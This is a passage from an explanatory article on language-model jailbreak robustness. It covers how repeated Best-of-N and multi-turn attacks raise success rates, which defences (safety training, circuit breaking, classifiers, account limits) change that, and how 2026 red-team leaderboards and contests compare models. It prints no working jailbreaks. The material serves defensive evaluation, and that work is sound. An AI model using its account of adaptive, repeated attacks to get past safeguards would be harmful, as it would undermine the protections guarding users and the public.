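The method also assumes that users' queries resemble those in the test, and that users don't adapt to the model's refusals. If people share a new kind of jailbreak after release, the earlier sample provides little information about it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues address a related gap in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They measure rare harmful outputs, which they argue are overlooked by tests focused on finding harmful inputs.

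### When attempts affect one another

Kazdan and colleagues assume that each attempt is independent and has the same probability of success, p. Best-of-N comes close to this in a laboratory because it ignores earlier refusals. Outside the laboratory, both the user and the service can react to earlier attempts.

A user who learns from refusals may raise p over time. If p_t is the chance of success on attempt t, given that all earlier attempts failed, the chance of success within N attempts becomes

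$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_N)$$

If p_t rises during the run, a forecast from the first few attempts will be too low. Best-of-N results therefore don't set an upper limit on what a skilled attacker could do with the same number of attempts.

A service can also lower the chance that repeated attempts succeed. Suppose the bakery notices the repeated questions and fixes the assistant after 200 attempts. If each attempt before the fix has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the ginger cake recipe, a customer has an 18% chance of getting it before the fix and no chance afterwards.

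Now suppose the bakery bars customers instead, with a 1% chance of doing so after each failed attempt. If r is that chance, the probability that the customer ever gets the recipe is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)r}$$

This comes to 92% for the lemon cake, 9% for the ginger cake and 0.1% for the plum cake, or 34% on average. If no customers are barred, the average is 36.5% after 100 attempts and approaches 100% as N grows. Barring customers keeps it from exceeding 34%, provided that they stay away. Even a modest chance of being caught protects the well-guarded recipes far more than the lemon cake, because getting them takes many more attempts.

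## What defences change

A defence can lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It can also block a request however many times someone tries it, or limit how many attempts a person gets. For example, the bakery could train its assistant to refuse requests for secret recipes more reliably, add a filter that always recognises nine of its ten secret recipes, or bar customers after ten tries. Each of these defences can increase over-refusal, computation or delay.

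Lowering p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, helps less against repeated attempts than a single-attempt benchmark suggests. If a defence divides every p by 100, 10,000 attempts give roughly the attack success rate that 100 gave before. For text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate at 10,000 attempts would fall from 78% to about 41%, or to nearer 30% after correcting for the bootstrap's bias.

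### Further safety training

Developers can use further safety training to teach a model to refuse jailbreaks that people or automated attackers have found. This mainly lowers p, and it adds no computation or delay once the model is in use. The protection is least certain for inputs unlike those in the training data.

OpenAI used training of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, before the current GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that automated attackers wrote specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training,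 to check that GPT-6 Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers.

A model that refuses 91.5% of jailbreak prompts still fails on 8.5%, and repeated attempts make at least one failure more likely. Another test in the system card measures this cumulative risk, using attackers who hold a conversation and adapt to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the pass rate is 100% minus ASR@n. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training. OpenAI ran both tests without its classifiers, so they measure the model alone.

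Safety training that goes too far produces over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives rates for both behaviours, using plain requests sent as single messages across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the model in two settings, the developer API without a system prompt and its chat service, Claude.ai, with a system prompt that adds safety instructions. Neither setting included the classifiers.

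| Model | Harmful replies, API | Harmful replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

Without the system prompt, the newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused these questions but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm, and many of these replies counted as harmful under the deliberately strict grading.

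The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies about elevenfold and led to roughly one more refusal per 300 harmless requests. That is a small downside for the improvement, but the test used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the figures don't measure how well the instructions work against repeated attempts.

### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in 2024 as a way to train a model's internal states directly. Suppose **h** is the list of activations that the original model produces for a piece of text, and **h′** is the list that the retrained model produces. For harmful text, the training pushes down

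$$\max\bigl(0,\cos(\mathbf{h}',\mathbf{h})\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The model therefore learns to avoid the internal states that previously led to harmful content, and its reply tends to become incoherent. For harmless text, the training keeps the distance between **h′** and **h** small so ordinary answers stay the same.

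Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Circuit breaking should help with this weakness, because a model that has it can start a harmful answer and still fail to finish it.

After 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers to 52% of the requests from a Llama 3 model with circuit breaking and 94% from a comparable model without it. They also tested Cygnet, a commercial system from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, and got harmful answers to 67% of requests. They had adjusted the test conditions for Cygnet, so its higher rate doesn't mean that the additional defences made it less robust.

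The result doesn't show whether circuit breaking made success on the other 76 or so requests impossible or only very rare. Circuit breaking doesn't make the model more expensive to run, because it changes the model itself. Hughes and colleagues sent only harmful requests, so their test couldn't measure whether circuit breaking increased over-refusal.

### Answering several altered copies

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas proposed in 2023, uses random perturbations as a defence. The best-known automated jailbreaks at the time relied on strings of text that an algorithm had tuned character by character, and small changes to the characters usually made them fail. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of each input, gets a reply to each, checks which replies look like successful jailbreaks, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. On several models of the time,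 this cut the success rate of such an attack to below 1%.

Best-of-N is a different problem, because it relies on random changes instead of being spoiled by them. A majority vote could still help. If each of five copies independently has a chance p of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least three do is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j}\approx 10p^{3}\quad\text{for small }p$$

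With voting, a recipe with a p of 10% would leak on 0.9% of attempts, and one with a p of 1% on only about one attempt in 100,000. But if p were 60%, voting would raise the leak rate to 68%. These figures are calculated, not measured in tests, and they assume that the system recognises every harmful reply and that the copies fail independently.

Processing five altered copies of each message takes about five times as much computing, even when the message is harmless. The alterations can also make a harmless question harder to understand, so ordinary users may get worse answers.

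### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before replying may help a model recognise what a badly misspelled question is asking for. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, more compute for reasoning, without training them specifically against the attacks. Success rates fell for a variety of attacks, in many cases towards zero, although there were important exceptions.

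The reported success rate is the share of sampled replies in which an attack succeeded, which is close to an average of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A rate that tends towards zero as reasoning increases can still be above zero at the amount of reasoning a company is willing to pay for. The Best-of-N result for o1-mini shows how much even a small p can matter over repeated attempts.

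Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But when outsiders could read the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model can reveal secret information in its reasoning even if its final answer refuses to share it.

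The benefit of additional reasoning also depends on how robust the model is without it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that additional reasoning greatly helped models that were already fairly robust, and that model size didn't explain the difference. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble something in the training data, so even light training on attacked inputs should make later reasoning more effective. If this is right, adversarial training and reasoning together protect a model better than their separate results suggest, and reasoning alone should help least against unfamiliar inputs.

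Reasoning uses extra computation and time on every request, harmful or not. Users can no longer turn it off in some models. For example, Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 only with reasoning switched on.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier can block a harmful reply after the chat model has failed to refuse. Classifiers that read outputs have a particular advantage against perturbations, because a usable harmful reply is still recognisable however strangely the prompt is spelled.

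*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a pair of classifiers that protect a chat model. The "constitution" is a written description of the content to block and the content to allow. A language model uses it to generate training examples, so the developers can cover a new threat by changing the description and generating more. The training data also includes altered versions of the examples, and large numbers of harmless ones to limit over-refusal. One classifier checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

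Anthropic tested an early version with a bug bounty. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. But this version refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power for everyday use.

Anthropic then tested an improved version of its classifiers on about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to block 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. On ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

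In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight forbidden questions. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The classifiers had made success rare, even for people who adapted to them.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), replaces the separate output check with a classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation. The context matters because a reply like "About 200 grams" means nothing alone but gives away part of a recipe if the customer has just asked how much sugar goes into the lemon cake.

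To save computing, the successor screens all traffic cheaply and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. If the cheap screen costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive classifier costs c₂, and the screen passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

Suppose the screen adds 1% to the compute needed for a reply, the classifier adds 50%, and the screen passes one exchange in 20 to the classifier. Together they add an average of 3.5%, compared with 50% if the classifier checked every exchange. The risk is that the classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the screen misses.

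Part of the screening uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the chat model's own activations. They add very little computation because the model already computes those activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the full design cut computation fortyfold compared with running its conversation classifier on everything, and that it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The testing included about 1,700 hours of people trying to break it.

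### Classifiers on the models of 2026

Anthropic's later Fable models use the same two-stage design for cybersecurity. On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic, and a separate language model helps decide whether to block the exchanges the probe flags. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so a user with a legitimate question usually gets a less capable answer instead of none. The fallback also limits Fable 5.1 to about the level of Opus 4.8 on the cybersecurity tasks Anthropic tested.

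This protection affects some harmless work. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they caught were harmless. That figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because it counts sessions and includes correct blocks. Anthropic later found that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive programming work than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. The company accepts the extra blocking as a safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

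Soon after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed this, arguing that getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch off its separate safeguards. Both sides could be right about what they measured. A reply on a harmless or mildly harmful subject would show that the model's own refusals had failed, but it would be little evidence about the classifiers, which cover only certain kinds of content. Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't meant to prevent.

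Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own coverage test. Those examples were not specially designed to avoid detection, so the company also runs a test with an automated attacker. The attacker can send up to 400 messages to pursue a specific hacking goal in a sealed environment, and it is told when a safeguard has blocked it. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved the goal. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

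Outside testers also worked on Fable 5.1 before its release:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | about 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | no universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | over 6,700 prompts | no output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | automated attacker, 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | useful information on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

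Four of Trajectory Labs' sessions ended with a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. But in each session, a different, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well on their own.

These are good results, but they come from fewer attempts than the 10,000 per request in the Best-of-N test. If all of 10a Labs' prompts had the same chance of success, 6,700 failures would put that chance below about one in 2,200 with 95% confidence. If the chance were just under that limit, a person with 10,000 attempts could still expect to succeed. Skilled testers also adapt to what they see, while the Best-of-N program makes random changes, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

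Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, again with cybersecurity and biology safeguards that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as strong. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's safety and performance documents, lists an October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon, but the index itself contains no robustness figures.

### Shifting the curve or changing its slope

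In an online discussion of the Best-of-N paper, a reader said they had heard that defences against another kind of jailbreak shift the success curve without changing how steeply it rises. One of the paper's authors agreed that training on attacks had worked that way, but wrote that circuit breaking had changed the slope "a bit" and that classifiers would probably change it significantly.

The power law from the Best-of-N results makes the difference precise. If a defence divides every p by the same factor c, then N attempts do the work of N/c, and

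$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx a\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-b}=c^{b}\,a\,N^{-b}$$

The exponent b stays the same, so on a log-log graph the line shifts but keeps its slope. A classifier that misses one harmful answer in 20 at random, whatever the request, has the same effect because it divides every p by 20.

The slope changes when a defence protects some requests much more than others, which both training and classifiers can do. If the bakery's filter always recognises nine of the ten recipes, the success rate can never pass 10%, and the curve flattens. Voting over altered copies would also change the slope, because it reduces a small p by a far larger factor than a large one.

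In the Qwen2.5-7B results in *Escaping Alignment*, chat training shifted the curve of success against number of attempts and also changed its shape, because it spread the requests further apart in difficulty. The evidence that training only shifts the curve is weaker because it is less direct. It comes from a jailbreak that fills one long prompt with example conversations, and it shows how success changes with the number of examples, not the number of attempts.

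Circuit breaking is a form of training, so if it changes the slope, the division between training and classifiers does not hold. It also changed which requests Hughes and colleagues found hardest to jailbreak, which suggests that it protects against some requests more than others. But the slope comparison is shaky, because the undefended Llama model's curve did not follow a power law, and grading mistakes that ended some attempts early partly distorted it.

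For classifiers, the claim is still a prediction, because nobody appears to have published a direct test. Such a test would send the same requests thousands of times to one model with its classifiers on and again with them off. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but on a fixed set of prompts rather than across attempt budgets. OpenAI's test of Astra varies the attempt budget, but without classifiers.

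Repeated attempts help an attacker more when a defence misses at random than when it always misses the same requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. If the classifier missed 1% of cases at random, someone who kept using that technique would have an even chance of getting past it within 69 attempts. If it always missed the same few requests and caught the rest, repeating a blocked request would never work.

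### Rate limits, monitoring and suspension

Limiting how many messages an account can send reduces N, the number of attempts, but doesn't change p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. With a limit of 100 messages a day, 10,000 attempts would take more than three months, which gives the company time to notice. Such limits require little computing, but they slow down legitimate users who send many messages, including testers.

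Monitoring can alert a provider to each failed jailbreak attempt. If a filter flags half of a persistent user's attempts and the provider suspends accounts after five flags, the user gets about ten attempts. This limit protects well-guarded content far more than content that a single attempt can often extract, so account limits work best when training and classifiers have already made p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, small.

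A company can also restrict suspicious users before suspending them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. This lowers p for the people most likely to be retrying, without adding refusals for everyone else. For experts whose legitimate work looks dangerous, Anthropic vets people and organisations for access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

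Suspension makes a classifier's mistakes more harmful, because false flags add up over a customer's history. If the bakery's filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, a customer who sends 1,000 of them has about a 0.4% chance of losing the account after five flags. If it wrongly flags five in 1,000, the chance is about 56%. The bakery could count only recent flags or have a person review each case, but then a persistent customer would get more attempts at a jailbreak.

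## How frontier models compare in 2026, and why rankings differ

Four organisations that don't build the leading chat models compared them in 2026. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of single jailbreak attempts that succeed. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks, which are spread over a conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

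FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Cisco all found OpenAI's models harder to jailbreak than Google's. But their figures can't be merged into one ranking, because the tests use different requests, allow different numbers of attempts and count different things.

| Comparison | What it attacks | Attempts | Unit | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard*, July | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, hacking | 1,500 fixed jailbreaks, each tried on at least eight requests per domain | Estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5: $58; Gemini 3.1 Pro: $278; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none found, over $14,000 |
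| Gray Swan, benchmarks, November | Chemical and biological weapons | One | Share of attempts that succeed (chemical, biological) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4%, 2.9%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 2.3%, 3.3%; Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7%, 6.2% |
| Gray Swan, public contest, November | Contest challenges | 5.7 million messages in total | Successes per message | From 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) to 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
| Artificial Analysis, December | Widely condemned harms, plus harmless requests of the same types | Fixed test sets | Weighted mean of refusals and helpful answers | One score for each of 56 models |
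| Conley and Chang, May | Many topics, from profanity to murder | Per model, 2,006 single messages and about 466 multi-turn attacks | Share of attacks that succeed (single message, multi-turn) | Claude Opus 4.5: 2%, 11%; GPT-5.4: 3%, 25%; Gemini 3 Pro: 18%, 73%; Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning: 34%, 88% |

### The cost of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. Each jailbreak was a fixed text that could be used with any harmful request, and some included a scripted follow-up message. None adapted to the model's replies. FAR.AI left adaptive methods for later versions, although it notes that they can work particularly well against the best-defended models.

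The test used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains. FAR.AI first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. In the bakery example, a story that gets the assistant to reveal eight of the ten secret recipes is universal, but one that gets only the lemon cake recipe isn't.

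FAR.AI also sent each request ten times in plain wording, to see how often simple repetition would work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the tester's 500 | Plain requests answered within ten attempts (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

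Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both had an ASR@10 of about 0.3% on plain requests. Their results differed only under jailbreaks, much as the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had differed under repeated perturbations in 2024.

The $58 and $278 in the first table are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending on random jailbreaks for each model by the number of universal ones it found. It also estimated what an attacker would spend if they stopped after finding one universal jailbreak. In the four domains other than biology, this estimate ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both methods assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

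FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a hacking jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, whereas the estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success is $206. The two figures probably come from the two methods. The announcement also says the $58 attack on Grok works in every domain, but according to the technical report, FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

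For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. After trying 1,000 random combinations without finding a universal jailbreak, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations are universal. But the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. The limit is the same for every model and domain in which the random search found none, so it doesn't indicate which of the two models is more robust.

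Grading errors also make the counts uncertain. FAR.AI automatically checked whether each response complied, stayed on the subject and contained the expected harmful content. On 600 human-labelled responses, these checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, and FAR.AI would not have counted it as universal.

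The checks missed a third of the harmful biology responses, so even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. It can't be the whole reason, because the same checks counted ten of the tester's biology jailbreaks as universal on the older Grok 4.3.

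Successful jailbreaks that went undetected are a less likely explanation for the zeros on Claude and GPT. Reviewers read 200 randomly chosen responses that the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave to jailbreaks, and found no harmful answers after a second check of disputed cases.

### What a one-attempt rate leaves open

Gray Swan, the security company that makes Cygnet, publishes results on chemical and biological misuse for 54 models. Its researchers write the requests and keep them private so developers can't train on them. Gray Swan collects the jailbreaks through public contests, and they include single messages and longer conversations. The published figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

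That figure is an average over requests, and the same average can lead to very different results after many attempts. If the average chance of success is p̄, and attempts are independent, then

$$\bar p\;\le\;\text{ASR@}N\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^N$$

GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% single-attempt success rate on chemical misuse is consistent with an ASR@100 between 1.4% and about 76%. The lower limit applies if 1.4% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, since more attempts then make no difference. The upper limit applies if every request has the same 1.4% chance per attempt. If half the requests have a 2.8% chance per attempt and the other half have none, ASR@100 is about 47%.

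For Gemini 4 Neon, which had a single-attempt attack success rate of 5.7%, the corresponding range after 100 attempts is 5.7% to 99.7%. The two models' ranges overlap almost completely, so the published averages can't show which model would have the higher rate after 100 attempts, even though single attempts succeeded four times as often against Neon.

The one-attempt rate also averages over different jailbreaks. It would be 1.4% if one jailbreak in 71 worked on every request and the other 70 never worked, or if each of the 71 worked on 1.4% of requests. FAR.AI's test would find a universal jailbreak only in the first case. A model with no universal jailbreak could still fail often if many jailbreaks each worked on half the requests.

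In Gray Swan's contest from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people chose their own attacks and sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models whose names they didn't know. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and 1,179 people had at least one success. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunched platform offers $300,000 in prizes.

The contest counts each message as an attempt, which makes the success rates look low. Someone who needs 20 messages to get one harmful answer has a success rate of 5% per message, even though the conversation succeeded. Participants could also reuse a method that worked. The successful ones averaged 133 successes each, so the 2.8% rate depends partly on how people spent their time. If each model received a similar number of messages, even GPT-6.1 Terra, which had the lowest success rate, 0.3%, gave more than 600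 harmful answers.

### One message or a whole conversation

Conley and Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning as two. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could rephrase a request after a refusal, adopt a role or lead up to the request gradually. Many models did much worse under these attacks. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7%, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 73%.

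Three of Amazon's Nova models instead failed less often in the multi-turn test than on single messages. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning both failed on about 34% of single messages, so they looked about equally safe on that test. In the multi-turn test, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate of all the models, at 7.9%, and Grok had the highest, at 88%.

The Nova results also suggest that the two tests differ in more than the number of messages. An attacker in a conversation can stop after the first message, so with the same requests and opening messages, a conversation should succeed at least as often as a single message. Conley and Chang's multi-turn test must therefore have used requests or openings that were harder for the Nova models. The rise in GPT-5.4's rate may also come partly from different requests.

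Comparisons between models within each test are safer, but small gaps may be due to chance. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.5's 11% is roughly three percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation aren't independent. The five Claude models, which ranged from 11% to 16%, are therefore hard to rank.

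The clearest comparison in the study is between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, which Conley and Chang put through the same tests. Reasoning lowered the success rate of single-message attacks from 34% to 24% and of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%. This agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' finding that more reasoning made OpenAI's early reasoning models more robust. The 45-point drop is more than twice the gap between Grok with reasoning and GPT-5.4, so a leaderboard that doesn't list a model's reasoning setting omits important information.

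### Credit for answering harmless requests

A model that refused every message would do perfectly in all the tests described so far. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tries to prevent this by combining two rates. One is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, R, and the other is the share of harmless requests it answers, C. Four of the index's five component tests are versions of public ones, and the fifth checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The final score is a mean that gives more weight to refusals. If it is an ordinary weighted average, it has the form

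$$\text{score}=wR+(1-w)C,\qquad w>\tfrac12$$

Suppose the bakery's assistant refuses 99% of requests for secret recipes but answers only 80% of ordinary questions, while a rival's assistant refuses 93% and answers 98%. With a weight w of two thirds on refusals, the rival scores higher, 94.7 to 92.7, even though its assistant gives away secrets seven times as often. With a weight of 0.8, the bakery scores higher, 95.2 to 94.0. Both weights are defensible, but a bakery with one valuable recipe and few customers should prefer the higher one.

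Combined scores can also make large differences look small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists November 2025 results from a Stanford benchmark that averages five tests. On one of them, HarmBench, where 1 is the best score, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok-4 0.40. Grok-4 still averaged 0.84 over the five tests, because nearly every model did well on the other four.

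One of those four, XSTest, checks for over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. GPT-5 and Grok-4 both scored 0.97 on it, so GPT-5's much better result than Grok-4's on HarmBench did not come from refusing more requests of every kind.

It is harder to be sure of this for Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic gave its classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models. FAR.AI sent only harmful requests, so the wider margin did not lower Fable 5's score on the leaderboard. On an index like Artificial Analysis's, a model would lose points for blocking harmless requests if the test included the kind its classifiers block.

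Artificial Analysis began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right answer. This makes refusals easier to score, but a good result is weaker evidence of how a model handles disputed requests, where over-refusal is most likely to annoy users.

### The model, the service and the date

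FAR.AI accessed every model through its developer's API, which can reject a request before the model writes anything. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that each API blocked this way, averaged over FAR.AI's two request sets.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
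| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Hacking | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

All four services blocked most of the biology requests, and the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any model. Google's and xAI's services blocked none of the hacking requests, and FAR.AI found universal hacking jailbreaks for both companies' models. This pattern suggests that blocking by the service accounts for much of the difference between the models.

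Blocking requests before they reach the model doesn't account for all of the protection. OpenAI's service blocked only about 1% of the plain chemical requests, yet none of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal for that domain on GPT-5.6 Sol. The protection must have come from the model's own refusals or from checks on its replies. Claude Fable 5's own refusals can't be judged from the plain requests, because none of them reached the model.

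Other tests differ in how much of the service they include with the model. Conley and Chang say their results apply to models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without classifiers. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But when a closed model scores higher, the reason may be its safety training, its classifiers or both. Artificial Analysis also reports refusals by the service and by the model separately, which helps to distinguish the effects of training and classifiers.

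The date of a test matters because companies can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the problem and restored access on 1 July. FAR.AI tested the repaired service in the week of 13 July, and its hacking results might have been different in June.

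FAR.AI's settings also varied slightly between models. It first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the others at high reasoning. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference, if anything, put the two best performers at a disadvantage.

Results also depend on how old the attacks are and who has seen them. Developers can block well-known jailbreaks, but some don't. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gray Swan's private requests and the attacks FAR.AI withheld avoid the problem of publicity, but outsiders can't check them. FAR.AI also gave the developers an unredacted report so they could improve their safeguards. Later models may therefore do better on the same test without improving as much against unfamiliar attacks.

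### Testers' commercial ties

Gray Swan sells its services to the companies it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers testing before release and a steady supply of successful attacks for safety training. Its tracker also includes a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL that apparently runs with Gray Swan's own Cygnet protection. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when customers believe that models are unsafe without them. FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it too tests models for leading developers.

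The comparisons are also not fully independent of one another. Cisco and Gray Swan are launch partners for Artificial Analysis' index, along with Nvidia and Microsoft, which build models themselves. FAR.AI and Gray Swan have run a jailbreak competition together.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the independence of outside testers and the state of their science. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others ask that testers who work inside AI companies keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Selling attack data for training might well count as other business.

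No evidence has emerged that these ties changed a published result. Cisco gains from alarming results, while Gray Swan has reasons to keep its customers happy, so agreement between the two is more convincing than either result alone.

### Which differences hold up

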